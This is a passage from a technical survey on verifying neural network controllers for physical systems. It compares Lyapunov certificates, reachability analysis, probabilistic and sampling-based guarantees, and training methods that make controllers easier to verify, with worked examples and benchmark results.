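The certified region for the lidar quadrotor grew 164-fold in volume, but in eight dimensions that makes it only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Yang and colleagues report that simulations succeeded from most of the box, while their proof covers 0.0007 percent of it. The simulations suggest that the proof is conservative, which the small percentage alone would not show, because the controller may fail from many of the uncertified starts. If the true region fills half the box, it has about 75,000 times the volume of the certified one and is about four times as wide in each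 direction.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, address how to choose the box. A fixed box cuts off part of the region if it is too small, and if it is large, nearly all random samples fall outside the region. For a cart with a pole, the final region filled less than 1 percent of the box. Li, Zhong and colleagues start with a small box and enlarge it to include the states that converging trajectories pass through.

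Their training also aims at a special Lyapunov function, described by Zubov's theorem, that reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ converges to zero from every start between −1 and 1 and from no other. One such function is

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²),

which equals 1 at x = ±1. A network that approximates W well therefore indicates where the true boundary lies. The certified regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those of earlier methods. Each method trained its own controller, so part of this gain may come from better control rather than a less conservative proof.

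*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) enlarges the certified region after training, without changing the networks. Some of the conservativeness in earlier results may therefore come from where the search stopped. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) covers disturbances whose limit depends on the state and demonstrates the method on six systems, but notes that the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Faster verifiers only partly offset this growth. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says that clipping reduces the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. Halving the time per piece lets a verifier split every piece in two once without running longer, but halving the width of every piece in all eight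 dimensions of an eight-dimensional system produces 256 times as many pieces.

### Sums of squares and other solvers

An older way to find certificates is sum-of-squares programming, which relies on the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. In the running example with V = x²,

V(x) − V(x⁺) = x² − 0.25x² = 0.75x².

The right-hand side is a square, so V never rises. For larger systems, a semidefinite program searches for polynomials whose squares add up to the required expression. This can prove an inequality over a whole region without dividing it into pieces.

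The sum-of-squares method requires polynomials, and its matrices grow quickly. Writing a polynomial of degree 8 in twelve variables as a sum of squares takes a matrix with 1,820 rows. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, which is another source of conservativeness. The polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 can represent a ReLU neuron y = ReLU(z), but each neuron then adds a variable. Yang and colleagues point out that the method can't handle their lidar, whose readings involve dividing by a cosine and capping the result at 5 m. Bound propagation needs only a pair of linear bounds for each of these operations.

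Mixed-integer solvers require piecewise linear equations, so users must approximate most plants. On networks from a 2023 mixed-integer method by Wu and colleagues, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart with a pole, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a simplified vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables.

The aircraft result depended on a programming error. Wu and colleagues meant to exclude only states in which all six variables were below 0.1 in absolute value, but their code excluded states in which any one of them was. On a box from −1 to 1, the error excludes 47 percent of the volume instead of one millionth. After they corrected the code, training failed. Shi and colleagues have since certified a controller for this type of aircraft in 16 seconds.

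SMT solvers such as dReal accept general nonlinear functions but are slow. In 2025, Li, Zhong and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Someone has to guess a certificate or train a network to produce one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes a function that separates safe starts from unsafe ones. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The value Jₖ(x) is the smallest distance that the system will have over the next k steps if the disturbances are as harmful as possible. It follows from the value for one step fewer:

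J₀(x) = l(x), Jₖ₊₁(x) = min( l(x), the smallest Jₖ(x⁺) over all allowed disturbances ).

A starting state is safe exactly when its value is positive. In the running example, let the unsafe states be those with |x| ≥ 1 and let the disturbance satisfy |w| ≤ 0.1. As k grows, the value approaches 1 − max(|x|, 0.2). From x = 0, the worst disturbances push the state towards 0.2, which is 0.8 away from the nearest unsafe state.

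In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation for J(x, t), which a program solves backwards from the end of the horizon:

min( ∂J/∂t + min over w of ∇J·f, l − J ) = 0.

The program stores the values at the points of a grid, so an unsafe region can have any shape. The program never has to enclose the region in a box or a zonotope, which avoids the wrapping effect. The numerical solution still contains interpolation errors. Unless someone bounds these errors, the result is an accurate estimate rather than a guaranteed over-approximation, and a safety margin smaller than one grid cell means little.

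The grid limits the method to small systems because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per dimension, three variables require a million points and four require 100 million. The six-variable cruise-control model would need 10¹² points, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The twelve-variable ARCH-COMP quadrotor would need 10²⁴, although CORA proved the quadrotor's specification in 33 seconds by propagating sets.

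### Imperfect perception on a grid

The standard theory assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, extend it to controllers that act on estimates. Their framework, RoVer-CoRe, takes the controller as fixed and combines the sensor, estimator, controller and plant into one system whose only inputs are disturbances and estimation errors. It treats both inputs as adversarial and assumes that each estimate equals the true state plus an error within known limits.

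The first test is the taxiing aircraft from the previous section, on a runway that extends 10 m to each side of the centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and set the limits to cover a chosen share of those errors. Because the steering formula is simple, they could compute the worst error exactly. On a grid of about a million points, each value function for a 20-second horizon took at most 2 seconds to compute.

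The aircraft, starting on the centre line, stays on the runway if every error is within set limits, which can cover up to 99.68 percent of the observed errors. This percentage is not the probability that the aircraft stays on the runway. If the errors were independent and the camera took one image per second, about 6 percent of 20-second runs would contain an error outside the limits, though a single such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway.

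At 99.7 percent coverage the original controller is unsafe, but other settings of the same formula are still safe. The value function also shows why some settings fail. If the controller reacts too strongly to its estimated position, a wrong estimate makes it overcorrect and steer the aircraft off the runway. If it reacts too strongly to its estimated heading, the aircraft can drift off while the estimates show it as aligned.

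The second test involves a rover that drives among obstacles at 1 m/s during the lunar night. It estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark the error limits grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction and 0.02 radians per second in heading. Turning on the headlights resets the errors to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues compared a planning-based controller, whose commands they had stored on a grid, with a network that imitates it. They could find the stored controller's worst command by checking every entry in range. For the network, they used α,β-CROWN to compute bounds at every point of a four-dimensional grid of three state variables and time. Computing these bounds took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, while solving for the value function took 20 seconds.

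Lin and colleagues also tried random sampling on the stored controller, with 10,000 simulated runs from each grid state. The estimates missed many unsafe states, even though they barely changed after the first 1,000 runs. A collision may require errors that keep pushing in the same direction, and random errors tend to cancel. The chance that ten independent errors all fall in the worst tenth of their range is one in ten billion. For several of the missed states, they used the value function to find a sequence of errors that leads to a collision.

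The same computation determines when the rover should turn on its lights. For each state, Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can drive in the dark before it might reach a state that is unsafe even with perfect estimates. A policy based on these times kept the rover safe when it started from states that had previously led to collisions. The policy turned the lights on slightly earlier for the network than for the stored controller.

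### RoVer-CoRe and NNV

Lin and colleagues compared their method with version 2.0 of NNV, which propagates sets, on a simpler problem. The rover has one round obstacle of radius 1 m, and its controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Position estimates can be off by 0.5 m in each direction and the heading by 0.1 radians. Both tools compute the states from which a collision is possible within a given time. The volumes are in square metres times radians:

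| Time | RoVer-CoRe | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

At 2.5 seconds, NNV marks 29 percent of the state space as possibly unsafe and RoVer-CoRe marks 9 percent. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores for all the time horizons. RoVer-CoRe took 17 seconds for the network bounds and 10 for the value function on a graphics processor.

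Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect, because NNV enclosed its sets in a box after every step. But when they turned boxing off, the ratio at one second fell only from 2.38 to 2.04, so about three quarters of the excess over 1 must come from other approximations in the set-based analysis. Without boxing, the number of sets also grew so fast that NNV could not go much beyond one second.

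RoVer-CoRe's sets are also too large, because at each state it allows every command between the lower and upper bounds on the network's output, including commands that no permitted error would produce. In the lunar test, the network's unsafe sets were consistently larger than those of the controller it imitates. Lin and colleagues attribute this to both imperfect imitation and loose bounds, but the comparison can't separate their effects. Tighter bounds would reduce the excess caused by loose bounds but would take longer to compute at each of the grid's 100 million points.

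## Guarantees with probabilities instead of worst cases

A worst-case proof covers a wind that blows at maximum strength in the same direction at every step, even if this almost never happens. If the user knows how likely each disturbance is, a verifier can instead bound the probability of failure.

In the running example with a disturbance, x⁺ = 0.5x + w, suppose w is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] and independent from step to step. Its variance is 0.1²/3 ≈ 0.0033. Each step divides the variance of the state by four and adds the variance of w, so the long-run variance s² satisfies s² = s²/4 + 0.0033. The standard deviation s is about 0.067, whereas the worst-case band is ±0.2. The state is outside ±0.15 at only one step in 144, and outside ±0.19 at less than one in a million, because reaching those values takes several large disturbances in the same direction. A requirement to stay within ±0.15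 fails in the worst case but holds at more than 99 percent of steps.

Probabilistic guarantees can also cover unbounded disturbances, such as normally distributed noise, which have no worst-case band. But with such noise the running example would eventually leave any bounded region, so the guarantee has to be for a stated time span. At ten decisions per second, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per decision happens about once every 28 hours.

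### Dividing the state space into cells

One way to prove such a bound is to replace the plant with a Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and, for each state and action, a probability of moving to each possible next state. A program divides the plant's state space into cells and treats each cell as a single state. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is, so the program stores a lower and an upper bound on that probability. The result is an interval Markov decision process.

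In the running example, the chance of still being in the cell from 0.1 to 0.2 after one step is 25 percent from x = 0.1 and 50 percent from x = 0.2, so the model stores the interval from 25 to 50 percent. The verifier computes the probability of success against an opponent who picks the worst value in every interval at every step. This is sound but conservative, because the opponent may choose 50 percent every time, as if the state were always at 0.2. Halving the cell width halves the width of the interval, but in n dimensions it multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ and the number of pairs of cells by 4ⁿ.

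Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, build these models from data, without knowing the plant's equations. They assume that noise acts independently on each state variable and that there is a known limit on how strongly the next state depends on the current state and the action. For each cell and action, they collect sample transitions and enlarge each observed next state into a box that accounts for every possible starting state in the cell. The fraction of boxes that lie inside a destination cell gives a lower bound on the transition probability, and the fraction that touch it gives an upper bound. A standard confidence interval for proportions accounts for the limited number of samples. All the bounds hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence.

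With κ cells along each of n axes, an ordinary model stores 2κ²ⁿ numbers per action. With independent noise, it is enough to store the probabilities for one axis at a time, which takes 2nκⁿ⁺¹ numbers. For 30 cells along each of four axes, that is 6,750 times fewer. The measured saving is smaller, about 24-fold for the planar robot below, because both programs store their models in a sparse form that does not list every entry. The table shows results with 25,000 samples for each cell and action:

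| System | State variables | Cells | Memory, ordinary | Memory, by axis | Time to build, by axis | Proved chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2,601 | 32 MB | 11 MB | 36 s | 99.7% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 162 MB | 35 MB | 97 s | 90.8% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB | 17 min | 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 80 GB | 3.4 GB | 2.3 h | 86.8% |

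The planar robot has nine actions, so its model took about 180 billion samples, which only a simulator can supply. With 1,000 samples per cell and action, the proved chance of success was 50 percent. These figures are for policies that the program computed, which assign one action to each cell. To check a given neural network, a verifier would also have to bound the network's output over each cell, which introduces the relaxation errors described in earlier sections.

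A model built from samples can never completely rule out a transition, since the transition may exist but not have occurred yet. The upper bound on every transition's probability is therefore above zero, and the lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Enlarging the observed states adds to the problem because it can introduce transitions that never appear in the data. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces intervals that start at zero to this step.

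### Certificates that fall on average

The certificates of the previous section also have a probabilistic version, which applies directly to neural controllers. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, prove that a system reaches a target before any unsafe state with probability at least ρ. They look for a function V that is never negative and meets three conditions:

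- V is at most 1 on the initial set.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe set.
- From every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − ρ), the average of V after one step is lower than V now, by at least some fixed amount.

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, such as the money of a gambler who plays only fair or losing games. If the gambler starts with 1 euro and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever holding 1,000 euros is at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would push the average above 1 euro. For the same reason, the probability that V ever climbs from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) is at most 1 − ρ.

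The tightness of the bound depends on V. Suppose the running example starts within ±0.1, the target is ±0.09, and states beyond ±0.18 are unsafe. The function V(x) = (x/0.1)² falls on average outside the target and equals 3.24 at the edge of the unsafe set, so the probability of failure is at most 1/3.24, or 31 percent. The function (x/0.1)⁴ also falls on average there and gives a bound of 9.5 percent. The true probability is below 0.03 percent.

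Verifying the third condition takes the most computation. The verifier computes the average at the points of a grid and uses a limit on the steepness of V and the controller to cover the states in between. To prove a probability of 99.9999 percent, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the initial set and the unsafe set, which makes it steep and requires a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also compute tighter limits on the steepness of the networks.

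With both improvements, they proved guarantees of 99.9999 percent for four systems with two state variables in under three minutes each on average. Their baseline, without either improvement, failed at that level on all four. With three state variables, one system reached 99.9999 percent in about eight minutes and another reached 99.99 percent in about seven. With four, the method reached 99.99 percent within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts. The controllers had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the procedure adjusted them while searching for V, so the proof applies to the adjusted controller. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) treats noise that acts in continuous time and finds certificates for some systems with three to five state variables where an earlier method finds none.

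### How many test runs are enough

Testing avoids grids and relaxations altogether. Suppose a tester draws starts and disturbances at random from the distribution expected in use, runs the closed loop n times, and sees no failure. As in the first section, a true failure rate of ε or more gives this a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that chance below δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

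For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this gives 2,995 runs. With the same δ, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9999 percent takes only 4.6 times as many runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, so a controller with a billion parameters needs no more runs than the running example, though each run takes longer.

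The 95 percent describes the test procedure. A controller with a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000 would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. A controller that passes is not necessarily 95 percent likely to be good, because that probability also depends on what share of the controllers tested are bad. The tester must also choose n beforehand. If a run fails and the developers retrain the controller until it passes the same 2,995 cases, the formula no longer applies. A test designed from the outset to allow one failure needs about 4,740 runs.

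The failure rate is an average over starts and disturbances, so a controller could crash every time from one rare starting position and still pass. A low rate also doesn't protect against an opponent who picks the worst case, or against errors that happen to coincide, as in the lunar rover test of the previous section. A rate of one in 1,000 is also high for a fleet. If 10,000 cars each meet the situation once a day, there will be an average of ten failures a day.

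### Fitting a region to the samples

A user may want a region that contains the state with high probability, rather than a pass or fail result. Scenario optimisation finds the smallest region of a given shape that contains all n samples. Because the region is fitted to these samples, they overstate how well it covers new cases, and the correction depends on the number of free parameters. For convex problems with d free parameters, the probability that the region misses more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most the probability of fewer than d failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability ε.

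With one free number, such as the half-width of a band around zero, the formula above applies and 2,995 samples are enough. An interval with two free ends needs about 4,740 samples, and a six-dimensional box, which has twelve free numbers, needs about 18,200. According to Nazeri and colleagues, researchers have also used scenario optimisation to build interval Markov decision processes for linear plants with unknown noise.

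Conformal prediction reduces each run to a single score, such as the largest distance from the planned path. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores. After 999 runs, the next one therefore has at most a one in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all of them. This figure is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the tester might have drawn. For a particular set, the tester can be only 63 percent confident that the chance of a new run exceeding the set's highest score is below one in 1,000. Raising that confidence to 95 percent takes 2,995 runs.

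Applying this to a closed loop means bounding every state variable at every time step, which is 600 quantities for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 50 time steps. If each quantity has a separate guarantee, keeping the total risk at 1 percent means limiting each one's risk to one in 60,000, which takes at least 59,999 runs. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) instead trains a simple model to predict the trajectory and uses the largest of its suitably scaled errors as the only score, for which 99 runs can be enough. The method then computes the model's reachable set and enlarges it by the error that conformal prediction allows. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) adjusts this kind of method to make the sets less conservative.

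### Conformal prediction in VNN-COMP

Kaulen and colleagues report that the tool NNV used conformal prediction on larger networks in VNN-COMP 2025. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), written in part by members of the NNV team, describes a method of this kind for networks that label every pixel of an image and are too large for exact verifiers. The method runs the network on randomly disturbed copies of an image and encloses the outputs in a convex shape. It then uses 8,000 more copies to determine how far to enlarge the shape. The enlarged shape contains at least 99.9 percent of outputs, with 99.7 percent confidence.

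For a street-scene network with 12.5 million parameters and 8.3 million outputs, this took 18 minutes on average. A network with 66 million parameters took 3.5 minutes, because the team used a simpler method with 921 copies and a target of 99 percent. The running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run and on the number of copies.

However, a "verified" verdict in the competition allows no exceptions, and a counterexample can be too rare for sampling to find. Suppose a network takes 3,072 inputs per image, as in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and fails only when every input lies in a particular tenth of its range. A uniform random sample would have a 10⁻³⁰⁷² probability of being a counterexample, but a search that follows the network's gradients may still find one. So the opposite CIFAR-100 verdicts of NNV and α,β-CROWN, described earlier, need not mean that either program had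 a bug.

### When the real environment differs

All these guarantees depend on the assumed distribution, and the running example shows the effect of getting it wrong. Suppose w is still uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] but stays constant throughout each run, like a steady wind. The state then settles at 2w, which is outside ±0.15 in a quarter of runs. With independent gusts of the same strength, it was outside one time in 144. The worst-case band of ±0.2 covers both situations.

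In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) object that data from a controller with feedback often violates exchangeability. Each state depends on the one before, so 50 steps of one run are not 50 independent samples. Treating a whole run as one sample avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if the controller changes in response to the result. If a planner drives closer to pedestrians because their predicted paths look reliable, the pedestrians may react differently from those in the data. Nath and colleagues also note that simulation-based estimates of reachable sets need many more samples as the horizon grows. A pass-or-fail test of whole runs doesn't, although a longer run has more chances to fail.

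Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh allow for a limited change in the distribution by letting the user state how far reality may differ from the simulator. This difference can be measured by the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between any event's probability in reality and in simulation. To keep the failure rate in reality to at most ε, the rate in simulation must be at most about ε − τ. For ε = 1 percent and τ = 0.9 percent, the minimum number of runs rises from 99 to 999, and the region must grow to contain 99.9 percent of simulated runs instead of 99 percent. If τ is at least ε, no guarantee is possible.

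This makes the method hard to use for rare failures. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in 1,000 requires a simulator that matches reality to within a tenth of a percentage point on every event, and checking that would take a great many real runs. In the change from independent gusts to a steady wind, the total variation distance is 1 because independent gusts have no chance of staying exactly constant, so no setting of the method covers this change.

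*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) bounds the largest conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) that any distribution with a given mean and covariance could have. CVaR at level ε is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases, so it reflects how bad failures are as well as how common they are. The method uses a semidefinite program whose matrix has one row for each input and hidden neuron, plus one more, which limits it to small networks.

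The bound is loose because it has to hold for so many distributions. In the running example, the mean is zero and the variance is 0.0044, so the worst-case CVaR of x² is 0.0044/ε. At ε = 1 percent, this corresponds to a distance of 0.67 from zero, more than three times the worst-case band. The bound is wider than the band for any ε below 11 percent, because it is computed from the mean and variance alone, without using the limit on the disturbance.

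Kishida's closed-loop test has two state variables, three hidden neurons and a single time step. For the round input sets in that test, Kishida's method gives the same result as an earlier method. A second test uses a digit classifier with 32 hidden neurons and inputs from six distributions with the same mean and covariance. For normally distributed inputs, the correct digit's score exceeded the highest other score by an average of 4.3 in the worst fifth of cases. For a heavy-tailed distribution, this average was −0.09, and the network misclassified 5.7 percent of the inputs. Kishida expected the certificate to hold for all six distributions, but the paper doesn't explain the negative value.

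Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the distribution and adjusts its prediction regions during operation. It widens them after each wrong prediction and narrows them slightly after each correct one, so the long-run share of errors approaches the target. Nath and colleagues consider this a weaker guarantee because it covers only the average over time. With a target of 1 percent, all the errors in 100 hours of driving could fall within one hour of heavy rain. The method also relies on errors to adjust its regions, which is acceptable when the error is a wrongly predicted path but not when it is a collision.

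## Building controllers that are easier to verify

Most of the methods so far start with a trained controller. But many different networks can do the same job, and some are much easier to verify than others, so engineers who have not yet trained their controller can aim for one of the easier ones.

### Same size, same skill, different cost

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares two image classifiers with identical architectures, one of which took about 100 times as long to verify as the other. Verification time depended more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) illustrates this with two hypothetical networks, one with 1,000 ReLU neurons, 100 of them unstable, and one with 200, all unstable. The larger network is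 probably much easier to verify, because its search tree has at most 2^100 branches, compared with 2^200 for the smaller network.

Both neurons in the running example are unstable, but two stable neurons can compute the same function:

π(x) = ½·ReLU(1 − x) − ½·ReLU(1 + x).

For x in [−1, 1], both neurons receive inputs between 0 and 2, so both are active and the output is −x. Linear bounds are now exact and multiply the set's width by 0.5 per step instead of 0.75, although the controller behaves as before. Plain intervals still multiply it by 1.5, because their error has a different source.

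A steeper controller can also be harder to verify, even when it converges just as fast. The stronger controller from the section on uncertain environments acts three times as strongly as the gentler one, giving x⁺ = −0.5x, so the distance from zero still halves at every step. But the relaxation error on [−r, r] also triples, from r/4 to 3r/4. Linear bounds with slope 1/2 then multiply the radius by 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 per step, so the computed set grows forever and these bounds can't prove convergence, although they do for the gentler controller.

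A steep controller also amplifies sensor errors. If the measurement can be off by 0.1, the true long-run band is ±0.3 for the strong controller and ±0.1 for the original. This part of the difference is real, so a tighter bound cannot remove it.

### Bounds as a training loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on sampled cases. Certified training uses a loss that covers whole sets of cases. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, repeats four steps:

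1. Draw a small box around a sampled input.
2. Pass the box through the network with interval arithmetic.
3. Compute the loss at the worst point of the resulting output box.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this loss.

Propagating intervals through the network takes only about twice as much arithmetic per sample as running it. Training on the resulting bounds favours small weights and stable neurons, since both keep the intervals narrow.

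Training with interval bounds can produce a poor controller when the property to be verified concerns a closed loop. Let k be the strength of the controller in the running example, so that x⁺ = x + 0.5k·π(x). Plain intervals multiply the radius of the set by 1 + k/2, so training that only minimises this factor would give k = 0, a controller that does nothing. Linear bounds with slope 1/2 multiply the radius by 1 − k/4 for k up to 2, and by a factor that grows with k beyond that. Minimising this factor gives k = 2, the ideal controller, which brings the state to zero in one step.

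In Li and colleagues' version, the loss therefore comes from linear bounds on the whole claim, including the plant. If the claim is that g(x) > 0 on a box, training divides the box into pieces and computes a lower bound gᵢ on g over each one. The loss is the average of ReLU(−gᵢ), so pieces where the claim is already proved add nothing. As in the joint training of controllers and Lyapunov functions described earlier, training splits a piece further if its bound stays inconclusive. The method works because the bound is computed with ordinary matrix operations, so it can be differentiated with respect to each weight. For a planar quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

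Training a controller for verifiability improves a bound on its behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, so it steers away from controllers that perform well but are hard to bound. It also doesn't guarantee that verification will finish quickly. In the 2026 competition benchmark of image classifiers trained for verifiability, about 5 percent of claims timed out.

### Set-based training

Set-based training uses zonotopes instead of intervals and directly penalises the size of the output set. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced it for supervised learning. Because the volume of a zonotope is hard to compute, that method measures size by the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.

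Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. Their algorithm trains two networks, an actor, which is the controller, and a critic, which estimates the total future reward of an action. At each step it surrounds the measured state with a box of radius ε and computes a zonotope that contains every action the actor might take within that box. The machine carries out the action at the centre. The critic's loss is

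½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln d,

where c is the centre of the critic's output set, d its width, y the target value and η a weight. The first term is the usual accuracy loss. The second shrinks the set. Training treats the actor similarly, moving the centre of the action set towards a higher estimated reward while a penalty on ln d pulls the rest of the set towards the centre.

In the running example with strength k, the action set around x = 0 has width 3kε with the original neurons and 2kε with the stable pair. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the controller less steep or its neurons stable.

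Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting controllers for sensor errors up to nine times as large as with other training methods. They also tested adversarial training, which exposes the controller to specific harmful errors. Those controllers resisted the attacks used in training, but their verified worst-case reward was no better than that of ordinary controllers. They may still have been more robust, because the verified reward is only a lower bound and may be loose for a network that is hard to analyse.

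Training with sets takes longer and can reduce performance. Penalising only the actor's set made training 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training, and passing the sets through the critic as well made it 4 to 5 times as long. A quadrotor that moves only up and down reached its goal later because its controller kept speeds lower. When sensor errors are small or absent, such a controller can earn less reward than one trained the standard way. Adjusting the weights recovers some of the lost performance but sacrifices some robustness.

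The method doesn't guarantee safety, so the finished controller must still be formally verified. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains and verifies neural barrier functions at the same time.

### Rewards for stable neurons

A more direct approach rewards each stable neuron. If a neuron's input lies in [l, u], the product l·u is negative when the neuron is unstable and zero or positive when it is stable. Raising this product pushes the range to one side of zero. In the running example, adding a bias of 1 to both neurons keeps their inputs on one side of zero over [−1, 1], and halving the output weights restores the original function.

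Too much stability makes a controller useless for some tasks, because a network whose neurons are all stable is linear on the whole set. A controller that must cap its command at ±0.5 on [−1, 1] has to bend twice, which takes at least two unstable neurons. The weight on the stability reward must therefore be low enough that the network can keep the bends the task requires.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that such methods change the network, so the proof doesn't apply to the original. It instead proposes detecting, during the search, neurons that become stable on parts of the input set. The objection is serious for a network already in use but matters little for a new controller, since the engineer can deploy the modified network that was verified.

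### One navigation task, two controllers

The navigation problem in ARCH-COMP 2026 tests how much training helps. A robot starts at rest with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1. After 6 seconds, it must be within 0.5 of the origin in each coordinate. A square obstacle, with both coordinates between 1 and 2, lies on the straight path to the origin. The state consists of the robot's position, heading and speed. The controller sets the turning rate and acceleration every 0.2 seconds, so it makes 30 decisions.

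Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One comes from standard reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training. Sasaki and colleagues report these results, with the number of parts into which each tool divided the initial set:

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 parts | 22 s, 25 parts |
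| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | 33 s, 225 parts |

CORA ran about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller, and CROWN-Reach ran six times faster. CROWN-Reach needed 26 times fewer parts, but it processes parts in parallel, so having only 25 probably left much of the hardware idle. immrax again analysed a controller that acts continuously.

CORA gained the most, possibly because its developers invented the training method, which uses the same kind of set as their verifier. Other tools benefited too. In Wendl and colleagues' own tests of navigation controllers, NNV also verified only the set-trained one, although it took 32 minutes.

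Both controllers meet the specification, so in this table they differ only in how much computation it takes to verify them. With sensor errors, their safety also differs. Wendl and colleagues show runs in which small errors make a standard controller hit the obstacle, while a set-trained one is still proven safe.

This evidence all comes from one task, and a controller described as robust still needs to be verified. The double pendulum benchmark has a second controller, called "more robust", with tighter limits on angles and speeds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation within six seconds.

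### Controllers with a simpler form

Instead of training an ordinary network to be easy to bound, one can choose an architecture that needs little or no relaxation. In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, divided the state space into boxes and trained a network to choose a linear formula for each. The first layer replaces the state with the limits of its box, so every state in a box gets the same formula. For one system with two state variables and four boxes, the command in the box where both variables are negative was

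−0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂.

After training, the program reads off one formula per box and no longer needs the network. The verifier, LinCon, passes these formulas to Flow*, and the only remaining over-approximation is in the plant. If a set of states crosses the border between boxes, the verifier must follow each formula separately.

LinCon proved all 26 test problems, while POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, proved 20. The largest difference in speed was a factor of 438, when LinCon took 3.3 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 24 minutes. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, LinCon covered 15 steps in 18 minutes, while the other two tools completed only two steps in two hours. Rewards were similar to those of ordinary networks, and training took 6 to 30 percent longer on the four tasks with published training times.

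The small number of boxes explains much of this success. The cart with a pole needed 16 boxes, but the quadrotor needed only one, so its controller was a single linear formula. Control engineers have designed such controllers for decades without neural networks. This quadrotor task didn't need a complicated controller, so the result doesn't show that the method scales to tasks that do. Splitting each of twelve state variables into just two ranges would produce 4,096 boxes.

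Tools for ordinary networks have also improved. CORA took 33 seconds to verify 50 decisions by a quadrotor controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, although the two quadrotor tasks differ.

The continuous-time analysis of the taxiing aircraft used similar formulas for an ordinary network but left most of its error margins unproved. Kaulen and colleagues describe the LinearizeNN benchmark, in which verifiers must check margins of this kind. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 instances, so such proofs may now be practical, though the sample is small.

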